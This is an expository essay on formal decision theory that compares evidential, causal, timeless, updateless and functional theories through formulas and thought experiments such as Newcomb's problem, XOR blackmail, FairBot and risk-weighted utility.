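An agent that described the world in terms of molecules would first have to find the algorithms in it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask how such an agent would recognise that an opponent runs the same algorithm if the opponent's program is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

Finding exact copies would still not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They want the graph to have arrows to the opponent's act from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. With the payoffs used earlier for the imperfect twin, cooperating then scores 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Without the arrow from the agent's algorithm, defecting would instead score 1 more than cooperating.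 It is even harder to say what should change for algorithms that are correlated with the agent's but don't refer to it, or for people who have only a rough model of the agent. Arbital's tutorial expresses doubt that the probability rules for causal graphs can represent much beyond the same algorithm running in two places.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that equation (4) rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than the causal formula. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer subjunctive dependence in general. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

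#### Whether causal decision theory has the same problem

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that causal decision theory also takes a graph as given, so it is incomplete in the same way. Demski isn't sure that causal structure is easier to learn than the structure functional decision theory needs, though people may expect it to be. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might easily conclude that it controls the copy, and find it much harder to discover that the two run on separate computers with no causal connection.

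Existing methods for learning causes could therefore produce something like a logical graph, though Demski concedes that this would be an accident rather than a principled foundation. The example also depends on repetition, since an agent who meets a predictor only once has no past rounds to learn from.

Demski also argued that physics is mathematics, so causal suppositions must be mathematical too. Another commenter replied that causal suppositions about a physical system can be well defined by changing the system's state at one moment and letting it run from there. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

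Yudkowsky and Soares similarly accuse causal theorists of imagining an impossible case in which the agent's act changes but her decision function's output doesn't. Schwarz replies that when causal theorists ask what would happen if she took one box, they can suppose that her decision function returned "one box" too. They do have to hold the prediction fixed, but a prediction can be wrong without contradicting mathematics.

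### Conditioning while the answer is still unknown

Dai's approach doesn't require a graph. It relies on logical uncertainty, like that about the product on the Mars and Venus calculators. If an agent's probability distribution represents such uncertainty about its own output, every output it still considers possible has a probability above zero, and it can condition on each one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this in a footnote as an evidential version of their theory:

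```
argmax  E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)
 a ∈ A
```

The only change from the formula with "true" is that the agent simply conditions on the output.

Suppose someone adds 6288 and 1048 in her head and gets 7336. She is 90% sure of this, and gives the other 10% to 7326, in case she carried a 1 by mistake. If a calculator is right 99% of the time, then

```
P(display shows 7326 | the sum is 7326)  =  (0.1 × 0.99) / 0.1  =  0.99
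```

The calculation is ordinary conditioning, and it leads to no contradiction because she hasn't ruled out 7326. In the same way, the "mathematical intuition" in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has to estimate from the predictor's code whether the agent's returning "give" would make it more likely that the predictor's function returns "give" too.

When a reader asked why an updateless agent needs uncertainty about logic, Dai answered that this uncertainty makes it meaningful to condition on "I make this decision". One could treat "I" as a basic term in the agent's model, but Dai thinks this causes many problems. Dai instead used a mathematical statement of the form "source code X outputs Y", which the agent can condition on only if it is uncertain about mathematics. Demski added that ordinary game theory is enough for problems like Parfit's hitchhiker if we take for granted which part of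 the world is the agent.

The method stops working once the agent knows the answer. When the woman checks her sum on paper, the probability of 7326 drops to zero and she can no longer condition on it. Similarly, an agent that can prove what its own program returns cannot condition on it returning anything else. Soares and Fallenstein warn that conditioning on outputs could bring back the problems of evidential decision theory, including division by zero and misleading correlations like those in the cosmic-ray problem.

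MacAskill cites an argument that no suitable probability function could exist, because probability functions require certainty about logical facts. Demski thinks this argument is largely answered by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But he says it has so far provided only a version of evidential conditioning that allows for logical uncertainty, which agrees with functional decision theory in some problems but not others.

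#### Why Dai and the authors of the functional theory disagree

Soares wrote that the 2017 paper cites Dai little, and doesn't call the theory "updateless", partly because Dai doesn't endorse the paper's emphasis on graphs. As Soares remembered it, this was also one reason Dai declined to co-author it. Soares tried to make the paper's formalisation general enough to allow for conditioning, though he disagrees with Dai about which approach is better.

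Dai later gave three reasons in the comments on riceissa's post. First, conditioning on an uncertain distribution seems simpler and more elegant. Second, Dai knows of no compelling argument for using graphs. Third, Dai had originally specified updateless decision theory in terms of conditioning, and readers of a co-authored paper about graphs would have wondered what had changed. Dai accepts that the evidential version has unresolved problems and supports research on the alternative, but isn't convinced that graphs will solve them. Christiano's *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), which Dai refers to, treats the need to condition on the impossible as an important argument for causal decision theory.

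If the woman conditions on her sum being 7326, she also learns that she made a mistake, and she should become less confident about the other sums she did that morning. Setting the sum to 7326 in a graph instead changes the displays but not her opinion of her own arithmetic.

The smoking lesion raises the same issue. Suppose an agent knows its source code but hasn't yet worked out what the code returns, and believes that the code of agents with the lesion usually returns "smoke". Conditioning on that output makes the lesion more probable, so the agent may refrain. If the agent instead uses a graph with no arrow from the output to the lesion, setting the output doesn't change the lesion's probability, and the agent smokes. Anyone who thinks the agent should smoke will count this in favor of graphs, but whoever draws the graph has to know to leave the arrow out. Conditioning doesn't require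 a graph, but its defenders have to explain why a reasonable agent's uncertainty about its own code wouldn't include the misleading correlation.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version with neither a graph nor probabilities. The world is a program E() that computes an outcome, and the agent is a program A() that computes a policy. The procedure works as follows:

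```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy π:
        if Peano arithmetic proves "A() = π implies E() = o":
            return π
return the first policy on the list
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which statements about what programs return can also be expressed.

For example, suppose a blackmailer has read the agent's source code. He can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, but he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with 0 and tries "pay". It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then tries "refuse". If A() returns "refuse", so does the blackmailer's copy of A(), and he releases no virus. Refusing therefore provably leads to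 0, and the procedure returns "refuse".

The procedure didn't need to be given the fact that the blackmailer was running a copy of the agent, because a proof about the outcome has to establish it. Proofs can also connect programs that aren't copies. Arbital's tutorial describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

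Let S be "both cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The system can prove this implication from their code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. A related program, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

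#### When a useless proof misleads the procedure

The principle of explosion causes trouble again when the procedure evaluates an agent whose output is easy to prove. Suppose the world pays 3 for the policy High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and that A() is a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that A() doesn't return Med. It therefore also proves

```
A() = Med  implies  E() = 3
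```

because in ordinary logic an implication with a false first part is true. The procedure looks for the outcome 3 first. If it happens to try Med before High, it finds this proof and reports that Med is the best policy, although Med would really pay 2.

This can't happen when the procedure is choosing its own output. Suppose it returned Med because of a proof that it doesn't return Med. There would then be a proof in Peano arithmetic of a false statement about the procedure, which is impossible if the axioms are true. More generally, whatever policy the procedure returns, the first part of the relevant implication is true, so the outcome in the second part does occur. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with this analysis.

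This fix works for an agent that applies the procedure to itself, but it doesn't explain what would happen if the constant program returned High. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether that question makes sense, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. They conclude that logical implication may not be the right way to understand these suppositions.

The procedure also can't run on a real computer, because it has to determine when no proof of any length exists. It finds the best policy only if there is a proof of what that policy leads to. There may be no such proof if the world contains chance events, or if other agents are searching for proofs about this one. A version for chance events would have to use expected utility, and would need a way to condition on A() = π when A() returns something else.

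Proofs for every policy don't always help either. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent predicts well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Her choice depends on what she believes about the agent's method, but the agent treats her choice as fixed when it supposes different outputs of its own. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that better prediction leaves the agent worse off.

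Demski nonetheless offers modal updateless decision theory, a related version that uses the logic of provability, as some evidence that a workable notion of logical supposition exists. The theory gives a deterministic agent a precise set of possible worlds, based on what the agent can prove. He does not present it as a complete account of logical supposition.

### Whether there is a fact about which function a system computes

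Even with a rule for supposing outputs, the agent has to know where in the world her function is running. MacAskill extends his doubt about the foreign calculator to a predictor who simulates the agent. The agent should take one box if the predictor is running her function and both boxes if not, but whether the predictor is running it depends on how one interprets the simulation's symbols.

One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the foreign calculator and an ordinary one are isomorphic (their inputs and outputs correspond exactly), and that the theory needs nothing more. An agent who thinks "two boxes" can have a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes". The agent and the simulation may also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but this matters only if the payoff depends on it.

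This answers the worry about notation, but not MacAskill's wider worry about mappings that match the agent's function to part of the US economy. A natural restriction would require a mapping to hold for other inputs too. A competent predictor would have predicted differently if she had simulated a different agent, whereas a coincidental match with the economy would probably break down. But this restriction relies on further claims about what would have happened, and it doesn't specify how close a match has to be when the predictor's model is only approximate.

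Demski agrees that a satisfactory account mustn't let the economy change with the agent's decision. He suggests that logical suppositions might be subjective, as prior probabilities are for a Bayesian, so that two reasonable agents could differ about them. He admits that less indeterminacy would still be better. He also thinks we need facts about computation for other purposes. If an organism's suffering depends on which computation is running in it, there has to be a fact about which computation that is.

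MacAskill could reject that view of the mind, so the argument only moves the disagreement to another subject. He concedes that a version of functional decision theory might overcome the problem "with very major work", and says the best response would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm.

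## The formulas side by side and which differences change the choice

Nobody has a general method for finding an agent's decision function in the world, but in most of the standard problems we can tell from the story what depends on what, which is enough to compare the formulas. In each row below, the agent chooses the option that maximizes the expression.

| Theory | Expression | Beneath argmax | OBS = x a condition? | What the agent supposes | Operation |
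|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E(V ∣ OBS = x, ACT = a) | actions | yes | her act | conditioning |
| Causal | E(V ∣ do(ACT = a), OBS = x) | actions | yes | her act | intervention in a causal graph |
| Timeless | Σ U(o) · P("TDT(x) returns a" □→ o ∣ x) | actions | yes, before supposing | her procedure's output on x | logical supposition |
| UDT 1.0 | E(V ∣ π*(x) = a) | actions | no | her policy's answer to x | conditioning |
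| UDT 1.1 | E(V ∣ the policy is π) | policies | no | her whole policy | conditioning |
| Functional, equation (4) | E(V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) | actions | no | her function's output on x | intervention in a logical graph |
| Functional, policy version | E(V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, –) = π)) | policies | no | her function's outputs on all observations | intervention in a logical graph |

The row for causal decision theory uses Pearl's version. UDT2 has no row because Dai never gave it a precise formula, but its argmax would be over programs.

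riceissa looked for a problem to separate each pair of theories and needed only four. Newcomb's problem separates causal decision theory from all the others. Parfit's hitchhiker separates evidential decision theory from the timeless, updateless and functional theories. Counterfactual mugging separates timeless decision theory from the updateless and functional ones, which don't condition on the observation. The problem of the two numbered copies separates formulas that choose actions from formulas that choose policies.

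riceissa knew of no problem in which UDT 1.0 and equation (4) give different answers, and asked readers for one. The smoking lesion may be one, if the agent believes that the lesion affects people's source code, because UDT 1.0 conditions on the output and equation (4) intervenes on it.

### When the suppositions all agree

In most everyday choices, it makes no difference which operation the agent uses. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition for this. Every correlation between the act and another variable must be one that the act causes, except for the act's link to the decision function that produces it. Then

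```
E(V | ACT = a)  =  E(V | do(ACT = a))  =  E(V | do( FDT(P, G) = a ))
```

Suppose a guest at a party can bet $5 at even odds that the next ball from an urn will be red. The probability of red is 0.6, and nobody has predicted whether she will bet. Her graph is:

```
FDT(P, G)  →  ACT      →  OUTCOME  →  V
BALL       →  OUTCOME
```

If she conditions on accepting, she learns what her decision function returned but nothing about the ball. If she intervenes on ACT, she cuts the arrow from the function, and the ball stays as it was. If she intervenes on the function, she changes ACT and, through ACT, only the outcome of the bet. All three operations leave the probability of red at 0.6, so accepting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1 and declining has an expected utility of 0.

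Strictly, the last equality also requires her body to do what the function returns. If her hand slipped one time in ten, the functional scores would be 0.9 for accepting and 0.1 for declining, but the ranking would be the same.

Now suppose that half of all guests accept, and that the ball is red for 40% of those who accept and 80% of those who decline. The overall figure is still 60%. Here are two possible explanations:

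- On some evenings the host serves strong punch, which makes guests more willing to bet, and on those evenings he also puts fewer red balls in the urn. The guest can't tell whether the punch is strong.
- The host predicts what each guest's decision procedure will return and fills the urn accordingly.

If she thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline, accepting has these scores:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
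|---|---|---|---|
| The host ignores the guests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The punch affects guests, and the host fills the urn to match | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The host predicts the guests | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Declining always scores 0, so she declines when the score for accepting is negative. The evidential formula uses 0.4 as the probability of red in both of the last two rows, because it counts the correlation between accepting and losing whatever its cause. The causal and functional interventions both remove the correlation that comes from the punch, but only the functional one keeps the correlation that comes from the prediction. The causal score in the last row depends on what she expects to do. If she became sure that she would accept, it would fall to −1, and she would face the same instability as the man in Death in Damascus.

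### Six combinations

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two questions. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a graph of physical causes, or intervenes in a graph that also includes logical dependence. They call these theories evidential, causal and functional. The second is whether she chooses an act after conditioning on her observation, or chooses a whole decision rule without conditioning on it. They call these updateful and updateless. RULE again stands for her decision rule:

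| Theory | Expression | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E(V ∣ ACT = a, OBS = x) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | E(V ∣ do(ACT = a), OBS = x), causal graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | E(V ∣ do(ACT = a), OBS = x), logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E(V ∣ RULE = π) | one box | one box | cooperate |
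| Updateless causal | E(V ∣ do(RULE = π)), causal graph | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | E(V ∣ do(RULE = π)), logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

"Updateless" here means that the agent chooses a rule and does not condition on what it sees. The transparent problem requires both changes, because an agent who chose a rule but still conditioned on seeing a full box would take both boxes.

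MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule instead of an act makes any difference to an agent who still conditions on her observation. But Newcomb's original problem seems to be such a problem for a causal agent. She has no observation to condition on, and she takes both boxes if she intervenes on ACT but one box if she intervenes on RULE, because her rule physically influences the prediction.

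The evidential and functional theories in the same half of the table recommend the same choice in each of these three problems. MacDermott and colleagues point to the smoking lesion to distinguish the updateless pair, and to XOR blackmail, discussed below, to distinguish the updateful pair.

Some of the earlier theories are hard to place. Dai's formula conditions on an output, which suggests that it belongs in the updateless evidential row, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to classify it as functional because Dai and the functional theorists seem to have the same kind of dependence in mind. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation among researchers and philosophers, Abram Demski says that updateful functional theory is "basically TDT". The two theories agree about Newcomb's problem and the twin, but not about Parfit's hitchhiker or the equivalent transparent problem.

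### Updateless causal and updateless evidential theory

Philosophers have discussed updateless causal theory under names such as "policy-CDT". In principle, an experimenter could estimate the expectations this theory needs by randomly assigning decision rules to agents and recording their payoffs. A predictor could examine the assigned rules, so the payoffs would include the effects of her response to them. For ordinary causal theory, the experimenter would instead assign acts in a way that no predictor could foresee.

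Updateless evidential theory needs only a record of which rules agents follow and how well they do, with no graph of logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory, since the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers already consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion.

The lesion is the reason that Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, prefers the causal version. Barnett's formula intervenes on the policy instead of conditioning on it:

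```
EU(a) =  Σ  P(o | do(POLICY = "takes a in this problem")) · U(o)
         o
```

A policy here specifies only what the agent does in her present problem. Barnett shows why this matters with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year she could have preregistered for a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is the probability that she preregistered, signing up is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so she should sign up only if p is at least 0.5. If her policies also covered last year's choice, "preregister and sign up" would be the best policy, worth $50, and she would sign up even if she had almost certainly missed the discount. Barnett argues that if the agent is really uncertain about what she did last year, that act isn't part of the policy she is now choosing.

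#### Where the policy is located

A causal theorist who intervenes on a policy must also specify which physical thing the policy is. Barnett discusses a version of Soares and Fallenstein's virus blackmail in which the virus would cost the agent $150 and the blackmailer demands $100. After he has copied her source code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, she can rewrite herself so that she would never pay.

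An ordinary causal agent treats the probability p of an attack as fixed. Rewriting herself scores −150p and staying as she is scores −100p, so she doesn't rewrite herself. Soares and Fallenstein think choosing a policy wouldn't change this, because nothing she does now can influence the blackmailer's copy. Barnett disagrees, because he takes POLICY to be the earliest physical system that implements the agent's decision procedure, which here is the original source code. The copy is an effect of that code, so supposing a different policy also changes the copy, and she rewrites herself.

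The same question affects what an updateless causal agent does in the twin prisoner's dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues put the shared source code upstream of RULE, so setting RULE doesn't affect the twin and the agent defects. If RULE were the shared source code itself, as Barnett's account suggests, the agent would cooperate under the same formula. Even then, a causal graph wouldn't connect the agent to a twin whose identical code someone else had written independently.

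#### Meacham's proposal

Meacham (2010) approached policies through commitment in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster if they can't bind themselves. They argued that these cases don't count against the theory, because agents who could bind themselves would avoid the disaster. Meacham found that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it.

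Barnett writes out the alternative that Meacham proposed, called cohesive expected utility. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
EU(π) =  Σ  P(Cᵢ)  Σ  Cᵢ(o : π) · U(o)
         i         o
```

Here π assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Each Cᵢ is a probability distribution she might have started with before she had any evidence, and P(Cᵢ) is the probability she now assigns to having started with it. The formula is updateless because it scores a policy by these initial distributions. Meacham left the meaning of the colon open. It can stand for conditioning or for causal supposition, so the formula covers both updateless evidential and updateless causal theory.

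Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why a rational agent should go back to her initial beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, she needs to reason from an earlier time, when her policy could still influence the prediction, but she doesn't need to forget what she knows. Counterfactual mugging is different, because an agent who uses her knowledge of how the coin landed won't pay.

### XOR blackmail

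Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem in which the evidential formula gives a different answer from most of the others. "XOR" is a programmer's term for "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and she gives it a probability of 0.1. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if exactly one of these two things is true, and otherwise sends nothing:

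- The house has termites.
- The agent would pay.

The letter explains this arrangement and asks for the $1,000. It has now arrived.

Given the letter, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are, so the evidential scores are:

```
E(V | OBS = letter, ACT = pay)     =      −1,000
E(V | OBS = letter, ACT = refuse)  =  −1,000,000
```

An evidential agent pays. A causal agent notes that paying has no effect on termites. If t is the probability of termites after she has read the letter, then

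```
E(V | do(ACT = pay), OBS = letter)     =  −1,000,000t − 1,000
E(V | do(ACT = refuse), OBS = letter)  =  −1,000,000t
```

She refuses, because refusing is better by 1,000 whatever t is. The value of t depends on what she expected to do. If she thought paying and refusing were equally likely, t is still 0.1. If she was sure she would refuse, the letter implies that she has termites, so t is 1.

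An updateless agent compares policies by the prior. If she would pay, the letter comes only when there are no termites. If she would refuse, it comes only when there are:

```
would pay:     0.1 × (−1,000,000) + 0.9 × (−1,000)  =  −100,900
would refuse:  0.1 × (−1,000,000) + 0.9 × 0         =  −100,000
```

Refusing is better by $900. Out of a hundred such houses, about ten have termites whatever their owners' policy. The only effect of a policy of paying is that the other ninety owners lose $1,000 each.

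Updateless and functional agents use these figures and refuse. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives −101,000 for paying, because its formula subtracts $1,000 even when no letter arrives, but the verdict is the same. A timeless agent who updates first keeps the probability of termites at t and lets the letter vary with her output. If she supposes that she would pay, the letter comes only to a house without termites, so she pays with probability 1 − t. Refusing is then better by 1,000(1 − t), and the two options tie only if she is certain that she has termites.

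Removing the observation from the evidential formula is enough to change its verdict. Before the letter arrives, the agent's policy is no evidence about termites. Whether the letter is sent depends on both the termites and what she would do, so once she has seen it, each is evidence about the other. The correlation doesn't come from a hidden cause of her choice, so the tickle defence doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain that she won't, which leaves the expected utility of paying undefined.

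An evidential theorist could reply that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is true only because the predictor selects who gets a letter. The argument from results therefore depends on whether we count everyone who hears the rumour or only those who receive the letter. The transparent Newcomb problem raises the same question of whom to count, and functional theorists count everyone in both problems.

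Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had. Suppose each has termites and has received the letter. The causal agent says she would still have received it, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. The functional agent says she would still have had termites, but no letter would have come.

#### Whether the updateful functional formula applies

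MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful functional theory to disagree with evidential theory here, which means that it would refuse. They don't work through the calculation, and it isn't clear that the formula is well defined for this problem. To adapt a functional graph, they reverse the arrow from RULE to ACT, so that supposing an act changes the rule. But the rule influences the letter, and the agent reads the letter before she acts:

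```
ACT  →  RULE  →  LETTER  →  ACT
```

Pearl's graphs can't contain a cycle like this, because each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it, and no variable in a cycle can be calculated first. MacDermott and colleagues warn about a similar circularity in problems where a predictor responds to the act instead of the rule.

The agent could avoid the cycle by intervening first, because setting ACT cuts the arrow from LETTER to ACT. If she then conditions on the letter, paying scores −1,000 and refusing scores −1,000,000, so she pays, as an evidential agent would. Intervening before conditioning also gives the published verdict on the transparent Newcomb problem, which is to take both boxes.

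She could instead condition on the letter in the original graph and then suppose an act, which leaves the probability of termites at t, so she refuses. But in the transparent problem, if she updates first and then lets the prediction vary with her act, she takes one box. To get both expected verdicts, she would have to update first and then hold fixed everything she has observed while letting unobserved predictions change, a rule the published formula doesn't include.

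### Distinctions that the formulas leave out

Demski's warning that the familiar names refer to clusters of theories applies to both tables. In his comment on riceissa's post, he adds that the names don't specify whether to represent a decision problem as a game tree, a causal graph, a program or a set of logical axioms.

People also use the names differently. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger says that "functional decision theory" was meant to cover updateless theories that condition as well as those that intervene, and that the 2017 paper didn't make this clear. Demski also uses the name for updateful theories, which Bensinger doubts it was meant to cover.

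Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who took part in the same conversation, classifies the theories by whether the agent conditions or intervenes, whether she updates, and whether she thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. A physical agent chooses only for herself, here and now, while an algorithm chooses for every system that runs it. Garrabrant thinks the functional decision theory paper is mainly about this last distinction.

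Three questions with two answers each would give eight theories. MacDermott and colleagues have six because they think the third question makes no difference to an evidential agent. If she learns what she does here and now, she learns something about what similar agents do in similar situations, and vice versa. For an agent who intervenes, the answer determines whether she uses a causal or a logical graph.

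Demski would divide the third question further, by whether an agent thinks of herself as one instance, as all her instances making the same choice, or as a policy. The last two correspond to choosing actions and choosing policies in the first table. The six-part classification doesn't separate them, so it can't show why UDT 1.0 fails in the problem of the two numbered copies.

#### Other ways to score an option

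All the formulas calculate an ordinary expectation, which is a separate choice from how the agent supposes that it takes an option. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, can give less weight to good outcomes when they are uncertain. One version starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability.

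With the functional supposition, this rule still favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, by 980,100 to 1,100. But it can change the answer in counterfactual mugging. If Omega's prize were $250 instead of $10,000, a policy of paying would leave the agent with $0 or $350, and refusing would leave her with $100 for certain. The expected value of paying is $175, so an ordinary updateless agent pays, but the risk-weighted value is 0.5² × 350 = 87.5, so an agent using this rule refuses.

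The scoring rule also affects whether an agent will stick to her plans. Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed. On tails, the agent gets 100 units of utility. On heads, she chooses between a certain 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The risk-weighted scores are:

```
before the toss:  plan to gamble         =       0.75² × 100  =  56.25
                  plan to take the 40    =  40 + 0.5²  × 60   =  55

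after heads:      gamble                 =       0.5²  × 100  =  25
                  take the 40                                 =  40
```

An agent who follows the risk-weighted rule plans to gamble, but changes her mind if the coin lands heads. An agent who maximises ordinary expected utility prefers to gamble both before and after seeing heads. So under the risk-weighted rule, conditioning on the observation changes the choice even though nobody has predicted anything.

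Peter Hammond proved a general version of this connection between scoring and planning in 1988. An agent has to rank her options by expected utility if she meets two requirements in every finite decision tree: she treats the same remaining choices the same way wherever they occur, and small changes in probability never make her preferences jump. Someone who prefers another scoring rule must give up one of these requirements. The agent in the coin example could do so by choosing her whole policy before the toss and then carrying it out, as an updateless agent does.
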